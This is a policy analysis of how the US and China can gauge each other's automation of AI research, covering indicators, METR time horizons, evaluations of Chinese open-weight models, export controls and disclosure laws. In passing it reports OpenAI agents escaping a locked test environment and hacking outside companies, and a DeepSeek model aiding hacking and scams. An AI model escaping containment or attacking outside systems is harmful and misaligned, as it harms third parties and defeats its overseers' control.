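# What the United States and China Can See of Each Other's Progress in Automating AI Research

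## What each government needs to find out, and what signs there are

AI research automation means using AI systems to do AI research, such as writing code, choosing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. Companies that build advanced AI models now use those models to help build the next ones. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the practice for company researchers, officials and forecasters. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the workshop report, found that the practice was growing with each generation of models, and that researchers often start using a new model before the public can.

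Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, which may be one it has not released and may never release. The governments of the United States and China each want to know how far the other country's companies have gone in using models internally to automate AI research, but this work happens on private computers and outsiders can see very little of it. Analysts in both countries therefore rely on indicators. An indicator is something observable that is more likely if the rival has reached a given level of research automation than if it has not.

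### One research project, from idea to trained model

In an ordinary project, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn mathematics faster if it trained on easy problems before hard ones. Somebody first has to decide that the idea deserves computing time ahead of a dozen others. The team then tests it by comparing two small models trained on the same problems in different orders. An engineer writes code to sort the problems, starts both training runs, watches for crashes and fixes bugs. Somebody works out whether any difference between the models is real or luck. If the effect holds up at a larger scale, the team uses the new ordering in the main training run, which can occupy a great many chips for weeks. At the end, the company tests the finished model and decides whether to release it.

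Toner and colleagues divide AI research work between two jobs. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor runs and collect data. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and allocate computing power. Models have progressed most in the engineers' work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has estimated how often its coding agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using software tools) finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

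In the mathematics project, a model would probably write the sorting code and monitor the runs. It might well grade the small models' answers too, since companies already use models as graders on a massive scale. One company employee told the CSET workshop that they had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have written.

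It is less clear whether AI can choose what research to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites an experiment at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which suggests that they can. Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar five to seven days improved it by 23%. However, the models had a score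 to raise in that experiment, and there is no such score for deciding which problems a team should spend the next year on.

Research automation can be placed on a rough scale. At the first step, models assist people who do the research. At the second, people hand over whole tasks. OpenAI uses the term "research intern" for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it announced in September 2026 that it had one. The third step would be the "automated AI researcher" that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028, still under human supervision. The last is full automation, where AI systems drive the entire process. By its own numbers, OpenAI is on the second step. Those numbers measure how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace, a distinction that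 eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes about a related figure.

### Three questions that sound like one

A minister who asks an intelligence service "how far have they got?" may want the answer to any of these:

1. How much of the rival's AI research do AI systems do?
2. How much faster do the rival's models improve as a result?
3. What does the rival hold back from release?

An intelligence service could correctly measure how much of AI research is automated and still be badly wrong about how much that speeds up progress. Suppose models take over steps that used to fill 60% of a project's time, and do them instantly. The other 40% still takes as long as before, so the project runs only two and a half times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and some of the CSET participants expect it to govern AI research. Others expect automation to spread to the remaining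 steps and progress to compound. A third group thinks researchers will keep discovering new kinds of work that models cannot yet do, which would keep people central even if progress were very fast.

Anthropic is the best-documented case. In autumn 2026, METR examined the company with access to its staff, training metrics and the scores of unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), summarises the result. Capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats this as strong evidence that full automation is near, and as weaker evidence that runaway progress would follow. It argues that a shortage of computing power for experiments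 could still slow progress later, and that some of the recent gain came from progress being temporarily easier to make.

Mowshowitz pointed out that someone who looks only at public models can conclude that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same pace. That conclusion fails once the company's unreleased models are included. IFP likewise noted that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, ten months into the period in which METR found Anthropic moving twice as fast. Epoch AI tracks the whole field and METR looked at one company, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. Still, an analyst in Beijing who relied on public scores that summer could have reported in good faith that little had changed.

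Even METR's access did not settle every question. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A foreign intelligence service is trying to answer the same questions with much less access, and the companies have strong reasons to keep it from getting more.

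### Why governments ask, and what a trigger is

The CSET report warns throughout of surprise, because research could accelerate enormously inside a company with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating in the outside world. Toner and colleagues added that people would have less time to notice and respond to dangerous capabilities, and that researchers would understand less of what their own systems were producing. Rival states also have to consider who would gain an advantage. If AI systems do the research, a country with more computing power can run more copies of them.

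On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

A week later, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported the early count of signatories in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By August 2 there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways for the world to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated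 AI research. They argued that no company or country under competitive pressure will slow down alone, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Mowshowitz read the letter as a request to prepare, not a demand to change speed now.

IFP broke the letter into three claims: the companies are close to full automation, full automation would pose serious risks, and the option to pace is a good response. It found empirical support for the first claim, but the other two rest more on qualitative argument. It also found "pacing" too vague to act on, and proposed an if-then version in which governments would specify in advance which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading existing capabilities more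 widely.

A threshold of that kind, written into an international agreement, is a trigger, meaning a defined milestone that activates obligations when it is crossed. "AI systems lead most of a company's research projects" could serve as one if the parties could agree on what "lead" means and find out when it had become true. If a government fails to recognise that its rival has crossed the milestone (a miss), it may keep its promises while the rival races ahead. If it wrongly concludes that the rival has crossed it (a false alarm), it may slow its own industry or accuse the rival of cheating without cause. IFP warns that slower AI progress could mean fewer new cures and less economic growth, which gives some idea of the harm an unnecessary slowdown could do.

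Washington and Beijing are some way from writing such a clause. Their leaders met in September and again in November 2026, and the two governments have a bilateral dialogue on AI. IFP advises using that dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures, both of which come before any trigger. The public signals around the September meeting were mostly about vocabulary. China's foreign ministry said on September 26 that it "attaches importance" to President Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Ten days earlier, CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reported analysts' warnings about how little the two sides trust each other. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that, despite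 this distrust, both states could pace automated development if each could check a few narrow claims, for instance that a given set of chips is used only to serve customers and not for training. Amodo is developing verification tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

### The indicators, and which of them show from outside

Toner and colleagues sorted their proposed indicators into broad measures of capability, tests of specific research skills, and signs from inside the companies. The first two can give early warning, because a model must be able to do a task before anyone relies on it. Signs from inside the companies show real use, but they appear later and companies often keep them secret.

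The CSET list largely depends on companies disclosing information, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. A foreign analyst has to work out whether each indicator leaves any trace outside the company, and how late that trace appears. The answers probably vary from one indicator to another.

| Indicator | Trace outside the company | When the trace appears |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of research skill | Good for released models, which outsiders can test; none for unreleased ones | Weeks after release, plus the time the company kept the model to itself |
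| Share of tasks delegated to AI | Company statements and staff accounts | About a month at best; never, if the company stays silent |
| Human review of AI work | Almost none | Perhaps only after an accident or a leak |
| Division of computing power | Sites and electricity use give a total, but not the split | The total during construction; the split only through disclosure or inference |
| Rate of improvement | Scores of successive released models | After several releases, so possibly most of a year |
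| Gap between internal and released models | Hints in announcements and outside audits | Often when the held-back model finally comes out |
| Hiring patterns | Job advertisements and career moves | Late, since a company can sideline staff before it changes its hiring |

Tests of research skill are the most accessible sign, but also the most limited. Toner and colleagues arranged the skills as a ladder that runs from software and hardware engineering, through conducting experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership. In January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Full automation requires those skills, so the clearest evidence might arrive only shortly before full automation does. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how quickly models move up the ladder. If models went from the bottom rung to the next quickly, they may climb the later rungs quickly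 too.

To measure delegation, the CSET group suggested tracking the size and sophistication of the tasks that people hand over to AI, and the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve first authorship. Spending is a cruder proxy. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that AI researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Spending that much suggests that a company is using the agents for serious work, but a large bill could come from wasteful agents as well as useful ones.

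Human review means how often a person checks or corrects what a model has done. It may matter most for safety, and it is the hardest indicator to observe from abroad. A team can go from reading every change to sampling one in twenty without any construction or cross-border shipments that another government could detect. Even to an insider, a drop in review is ambiguous, because it can reflect well-earned trust or haste.

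Research compute is the share of a company's computing power that goes to experiments and research agents rather than to serving customers. Toner and colleagues proposed dividing it further into experiments designed mainly by people and experiments designed mainly by AI. The ratio between the two would show how far managers trust the models' judgement about what is worth trying, which is close to what each government needs to find out. Only the company's own records would contain this ratio, and the company may not track it.

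Most outsiders watch the rate of improvement. A company's researchers can measure how much computing power they need to reach a fixed level of prediction error in training. If that amount halves, the company's methods have become twice as efficient. Outsiders do not have those figures, so they estimate the rate from the test scores of released models.

### METR's time horizons as a measure of pace

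The best-known reconstruction uses time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages their successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for ten hours.

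*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check.

At that speed, every delay in the analyst's evidence matters. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about threefold in half a year. If a rival keeps its best model in-house for six months, the newest model an outsider can test has roughly a third of the horizon of the one the rival is using. METR's chart has the same limitation because METR publishes horizons only for public models.

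The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal steps on the chart also may not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so growing from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than growing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

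A larger doubt is how closely METR's tasks resemble work in a real laboratory. The tasks are tidy and self-contained, and METR compares its human testers to new hires who lack the background a regular employee would have. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. An analyst would therefore be unwise to read "27 hours" as "three days of a researcher's job". The doubling time is more useful, because it shows how quickly an estimate goes out of date.

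Trials can measure usefulness more directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), evaluators randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, but a foreign institute could repeat it with any model it can obtain, which is not true of most items on the CSET list.

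### One acceleration, several possible causes

Even if the evidence is good and the rival's models are improving faster, the analyst does not know why. The rival may have automated its research, but it may also have bought more chips and run more experiments without automation, found a better method, or hired people who brought know-how with them. It may also have used distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), which can reproduce capability without the research behind it.

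AI progress can speed up for reasons other than the automation of research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents a clear acceleration in several measures that seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Anyone who had treated faster progress as proof of automation would have raised a false alarm over what looks like the effect of a new training method.

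The likelihood ratio measures this weakness. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the rival has crossed the milestone than if it has not. If an analyst expects a sharp rise in the pace of improvement in 60% of cases where the rival has crossed, and in 30% of cases where it has not, because chips, ideas, recruits or copying can also cause one, the ratio is 2. That should change the analyst's opinion only a little, and a large change would require several independent signs.

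A government can also overlook automation that is already happening. A rival whose research is heavily automated may show no acceleration, because some step that still needs people or chips sets the pace, or because the rival keeps its best models for internal use. Toner and colleagues also warn that people who expect rapid automation and people who expect a plateau can each explain away the other's evidence, since one group may see a bottleneck where the other sees a problem about to be solved. More data of the same kind did not settle that argument at the workshop, and it will not settle it inside an intelligence service. The useful signs are those that distinguish between possible causes of a rival's progress. Extra chips draw electricity, recruits leave their old employers, and a copied model tends to trail the model it copied.

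## Reading research papers, released models and public statements

AI companies publish information about themselves that an analyst can study without spies or satellites. A technical paper describes how a company built a model and how the model scored. A released model lets outsiders check those scores and run other tests. An executive's remark is sometimes the only public hint of how the staff work. All of this is indirect evidence about automation, because a model's skills do not show how its maker uses it.

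The United States can learn more from China's released models than China can learn from American ones. Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test, and have published technical reports about them. The strongest American models are closed, so outsiders can study only their outputs and what their developers report, for instance in safety documents called system cards.

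### What a download contains

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model as of early December 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company put it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in early November. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses about 104 billion of them at a time, and can take in around a million tokens (fragments of words) at once. The weights fill 2.8 terabytes when stored at one byte per parameter. Running the model takes a rack of chips that a government institute can afford but most hobbyists cannot.

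Those figures help an analyst estimate how much computation went into training. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six operations by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. If Moonshot had trained on 30 trillion tokens, an illustrative figure, the product would be 6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion, or about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. The rule leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Moonshot expanded that stage for K3.1 Pro. The rule also covers only the run that produced the finished model. Failed runs and small experiments, where automated research would mostly take place, leave no record in the weights.

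A technical report may give the missing token count, but it rarely gives enough detail to repeat the work. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues on China's open-weight models, reports that Chinese developers seldom share their training data and code. Without the code, outsiders cannot look for signs of how much of it an AI wrote.

Companies can still be frank about results in their reports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's admission, in its own paper, that its V4 model "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months." Companies rarely talk down their own products, so an analyst can probably treat this as a low estimate of the gap.

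A released model also shows the minimum its laboratory can build, but how far the laboratory's real ability exceeds that minimum is harder to judge. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the material and practice environments it used to train K3.1 Pro, while keeping the model's general coding skills. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." A weak hacking score for this model therefore reflects what Moonshot chose to publish as well as what it can build. A company could try to reduce a model's AI research skills in the same way, though these overlap heavily with the coding ability that customers pay for.

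### How the US government tests Chinese models

The main official tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026 (CNAS 2026). Much of that work tests whether the models are safe for Americans to use, which doesn't help much in judging China's progress in automating AI research. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. For Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured how often its answers in four languages matched Chinese Communist Party talking points.

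The capability tests are more useful. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on May 1. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, with its best results in mathematics, software engineering and natural science. Overall, it lagged the leading American models by about eight months, whereas DeepSeek had put the lag at three to six months.

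In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, ExploitBench, a model receives 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and evaluators record how far it gets towards turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at this work. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the most capable models reached on an average of 20 flaws.

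The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack but little about how often it would. The network also had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

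The two institutes put such results on a single scale using a method borrowed from exam design, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that had an even chance would then solve it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's place on this scale was less certain than the other models' because it was based only on ExploitBench.

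CAISI tested the closed American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. A Chinese institute has to use the public versions, and when one refuses a task, the institute may not know whether the model could have done it. CAISI can therefore compare the two countries' released models much better than its Chinese equivalents can.

Hacking tests are only a rough guide to how well a model can do AI research. With downloadable weights, an American institute could measure that ability more closely by running METR's pilot experiment on research speed with Kimi K3.1 Pro and every later Chinese release. Private groups can run demanding tests too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which Zhipu's GLM 5.3 built working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

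### How far behind the released models are

Researchers usually measure an open model's lag in months by counting from the date a leading closed model first matched its score to the date the open model was released. The result depends heavily on which closed model they choose as the match. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on April 24, 2026, with several closed models. The reader put it five months behind a group of American models from November 2025, but eight or nine months behind if the match was Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro.

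The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka published the latest overall estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI has published a general estimate and, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), one for cybersecurity.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own, reported by CFR | DeepSeek V4 and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
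| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, overall index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | The same, on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | The same, on private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
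| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models | About 3 months |

CAISI's figure of eight months in April and Raschka's of three in December come from different tests, so they don't establish that China is catching up quickly. Only repeated measurement on the same tests could show a trend. The difference between public and private tests is more informative. Developers can prepare for public tests, and the questions sometimes leak into training data, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work, which makes up most of research. If Raschka's figure rests largely on public tests, it may overstate Kimi's ability.

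The choice of estimate matters because, at the doubling time METR found, a model three months behind has a bit more than half the leader's time horizon, while one eight months behind has about a fifth.

### Why the gap inside the companies may be different

All these estimates compare models that the public can use. The gap between the models that each country's researchers use internally also depends on how long companies keep a model to themselves before they release it:

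internal gap = release gap + American holding time − Chinese holding time

Suppose Chinese models reach the same public scores as American models three months later. Those scores are consistent with an American lead of seven months inside the laboratories, if American companies hold their models for five months before release and Chinese companies hold theirs for one. They are also consistent with a Chinese lead of one month, if Chinese companies hold their models for five months and American companies for one.

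Outsiders don't have a good idea of how long either American or Chinese companies hold finished models before releasing them. Moonshot published weights within about two weeks of launching Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, but outsiders can't tell from this how long the company had the finished models before launch. Chinese companies hold some models back. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July officials discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, "including unreleased ones."

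A country's open models also may not represent its best work. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed leaders, but that does not mean American AI as a whole is six months behind. Similarly, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a reliable guide to China's position only if Chinese companies publish their best work.

Once automation makes a model worth more to a company for doing research than as a product, the company has a reason to delay its release, and the public gap could shrink while the internal gap grows. CFR suggested in its account of DeepSeek V4 that the real gap may already be widening, because American companies use AI to speed up the development of their next models.

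Some prominent Chinese researchers expect the same. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, warned that China's success with open models could mislead people, since most American models are closed, and that the gap might be growing. Tang has no more access to unreleased American models than other outsiders do, so his warning is weak evidence of what those models can do. It is better evidence of what Beijing's advisers are likely to assume. If they believe that the Americans have much stronger unreleased systems, a modest public release from OpenAI will not reassure them.

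### What Chinese laboratories say about self-improving AI

MiniMax has made the most specific claim. When it launched its M2.7 model in March 2026, the company said the model could handle 30% to 50% of its reinforcement-learning researchers' workflow. It also said an internal version had spent more than 100 rounds revising the software that gives the model tools and instructions, testing each change and then keeping or undoing it, and had raised its score on internal tests by 30%.

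Outsiders who can run the model can check part of this by setting up a similar loop and seeing whether its score rises. They can't check the workflow figure, because only MiniMax knows how it counted the work or how often people had to step in. Even if the model does take over 30% to 50% of the team's working time, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at 1.4 to 2 times.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, spoke at the same January conference as Tang and described self-improvement as a gradual process that had already begun. But his main example came from an American company, Anthropic, whose Claude model had written most of the code for the company's programming tool, Claude Code. The remark shows that a senior Tencent researcher follows the subject closely and takes it seriously, but not how much of Tencent's research is automated.

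In a letter to Zhipu's staff when the company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, Tang named models that keep learning and improve themselves among the company's research directions for 2026. Analysts cannot verify a plan like that when it is announced, but they can compare it with the company's later papers and models. MiniMax also listed in Hong Kong that month, so executives at both companies were also addressing shareholders, who like to hear that a company is near the frontier. A company that really had automated its research might prefer not to disclose it.

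### An earlier plan to watch Chinese research

American analysts tried to collect this kind of evidence systematically before ChatGPT existed. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, a report for CSET, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (July 2022) used public sources to try to establish who in China was taking which steps towards general AI, meaning AI that works on its own in unfamiliar situations. They described the work of some 30 organisations in machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces, which they chose for their professional standing, accomplishments, published research and declared aims. They also built a database of people, institutions and research, and a prototype "watchboard", a display meant to alert analysts to important developments. They hoped it would grow into a general system for monitoring foreign technology, which they said the United States lacked.

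China's 2017 AI plan sought a "first mover advantage". Hannas and colleagues took this to imply a lead that would keep widening, because AI might one day generate better versions of itself.

The plan rightly insisted on Chinese-language sources, and it acknowledged that it might have overlooked a breakthrough in a provincial laboratory or one "hiding in plain sight." But its list of institutions soon went out of date. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which later produced some of China's best models, did not exist when it was written, and DeepSeek's rise in January 2025 surprised many observers. A watchboard built on published work is also better at showing what people study than how they study it. Two laboratories could publish the same paper on training methods, one after a year of human effort and the other after a week of work by AI agents.

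### Whether Beijing will stop the releases

Much of what Washington can see depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish, and in July 2026 that came into doubt. Reuters reported on July 7 that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese AI models. China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that the options went as far as barring public release. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) notes that the US Commerce Department had placed its own controls on Anthropic's latest products in early June, because of their hacking abilities, and later removed them.

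Over the next few weeks, however, Beijing still appeared to support open releases. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, and a day later President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, while also calling for monitoring and early-warning systems. Moonshot released the model's weights on July 27. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, expressing surprise that Beijing still allowed the release of such a capable model.

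On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries formally proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). They exempted technology that is already public and invited comments until November 15. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register and state the recipient, destination and intended use before they transfer a listed technology abroad.

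Under the draft rules, companies that make AI technology open source would qualify for automatic licences, which are granted more or less on application, a ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The rules do not cover foreign customers who use a model over the internet through an app, a website or a programming interface (API).

The restrictions could still apply to the best models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) relays an explanation from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The account lists three markers for large models: more than 10^26 operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data", and restrict those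 trained on "important data", whatever their size. The account also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release open-source models.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the size marker, and Moonshot released its weights about three weeks after the draft appeared. The July talks led to a registration system and a proposed licensing regime, and open releases continued. Beijing now has a procedure it could use to slow or refuse a release, and the final rules may be stricter than the draft. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw the draft as a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights.

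Beijing will probably use that power sparingly. The Jamestown Foundation describes open weights as a hedge against American chip controls and a way to build demand for Chinese chips. Huawei, for example, announced that its processors would run K3.1 Pro. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a shift to closed models since DeepSeek's breakthrough, "yet the open releases have kept coming."

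If they did stop, Washington would probably still have API access, and the Kimi K3 test gives some idea of how useful that would be. CAISI and UK AISI published the results on July 23, four days before the weights came out. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only selected tests, which made their estimate less certain. A company that hosts its own model can also see the testers' questions, change the model between sessions or close their accounts.

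An article in Just Security points out that Americans who have a model's weights can inspect it, retrain it and run it entirely on their own hardware. Retraining is especially valuable to an analyst because it can show whether a little more training brings out a skill the model seems to lack. If weights were no longer released, Washington would also lose the parameter counts it uses to estimate training compute, unless companies kept announcing them.

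Americans would still have the models they had already downloaded, but those models would become less useful as evidence as newer models surpassed them. At METR's current doubling time, the time horizons of frontier models grow about tenfold in a year.

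## Using company disclosures and regulators' access

Downloaded weights show what a company can build, but analysts usually depend on the company to disclose how it works, including how much research its models do and how often people check them. If OpenAI publishes a figure on its website, analysts in Beijing can read it the same day. If OpenAI gives the figure to the US Commerce Department in confidence, Washington learns about its own industry, but Beijing doesn't see the figure unless someone leaks or steals it.

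### What American companies publish

American companies release a system card with most major models, describing how they tested the model and what risks they found. Some also publish figures on their own research, such as OpenAI's success rates for its coding agents. Toner and colleagues found that evidence on research automation depends almost entirely on voluntary releases like these, which they called patchy. In one of their examples, Anthropic's security engineers give Claude the error records when a system fails, and tracing the problem takes a third of the 10 to 15 minutes it used to. Participants at the CSET workshop confirmed in private conversations that such use was widespread and more than marketing.

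Some newer results concern judgement, which ordinary benchmarks barely measure. IFP cites eight months of Anthropic's findings on open-ended problems that its technical staff work on. The models improved quickly on these problems, which had no clear specification and required them to come up with several approaches and choose among them. Anthropic ran and published this work itself, and by September 2026 it had also issued a prospectus to sell shares, which gave it a reason to impress investors.

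A company's safety policy can also force it to disclose information. In August, OpenAI told reporters that it had paused training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Altman had linked the pause to the July breach, but the company now said it had also paused because it had rated an unreleased model called Astra a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own policy required a pause. Any reader in Beijing could now learn that the model existed, what it was called, and that its hacking skills had reached the top of the company's scale.

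Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a similar policy, under which the company adds safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. When Anthropic announces new safeguards, outsiders can therefore infer that a model has probably crossed a threshold.

### What American rules require about internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from their own use of their models. Every three months, unless they agree on another schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act also requires a public framework that covers internally deployed models.

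IFP points out that neither law requires companies to disclose anything specific about automated research. Both address catastrophic risks. A company whose models ran nine-tenths of its research could truthfully report that it saw little risk of mass casualties, without telling California how much of the research was automated. IFP adds that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident. California counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. SB 53 does protect employees who report a catastrophic danger, so a worried researcher might tell the state more than the company does.

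A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further by requiring large developers to publish how they decide whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to release it. They would also have to send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill counts loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so if it had been law in July, OpenAI would probably have had to tell the Commerce Department about its agents.

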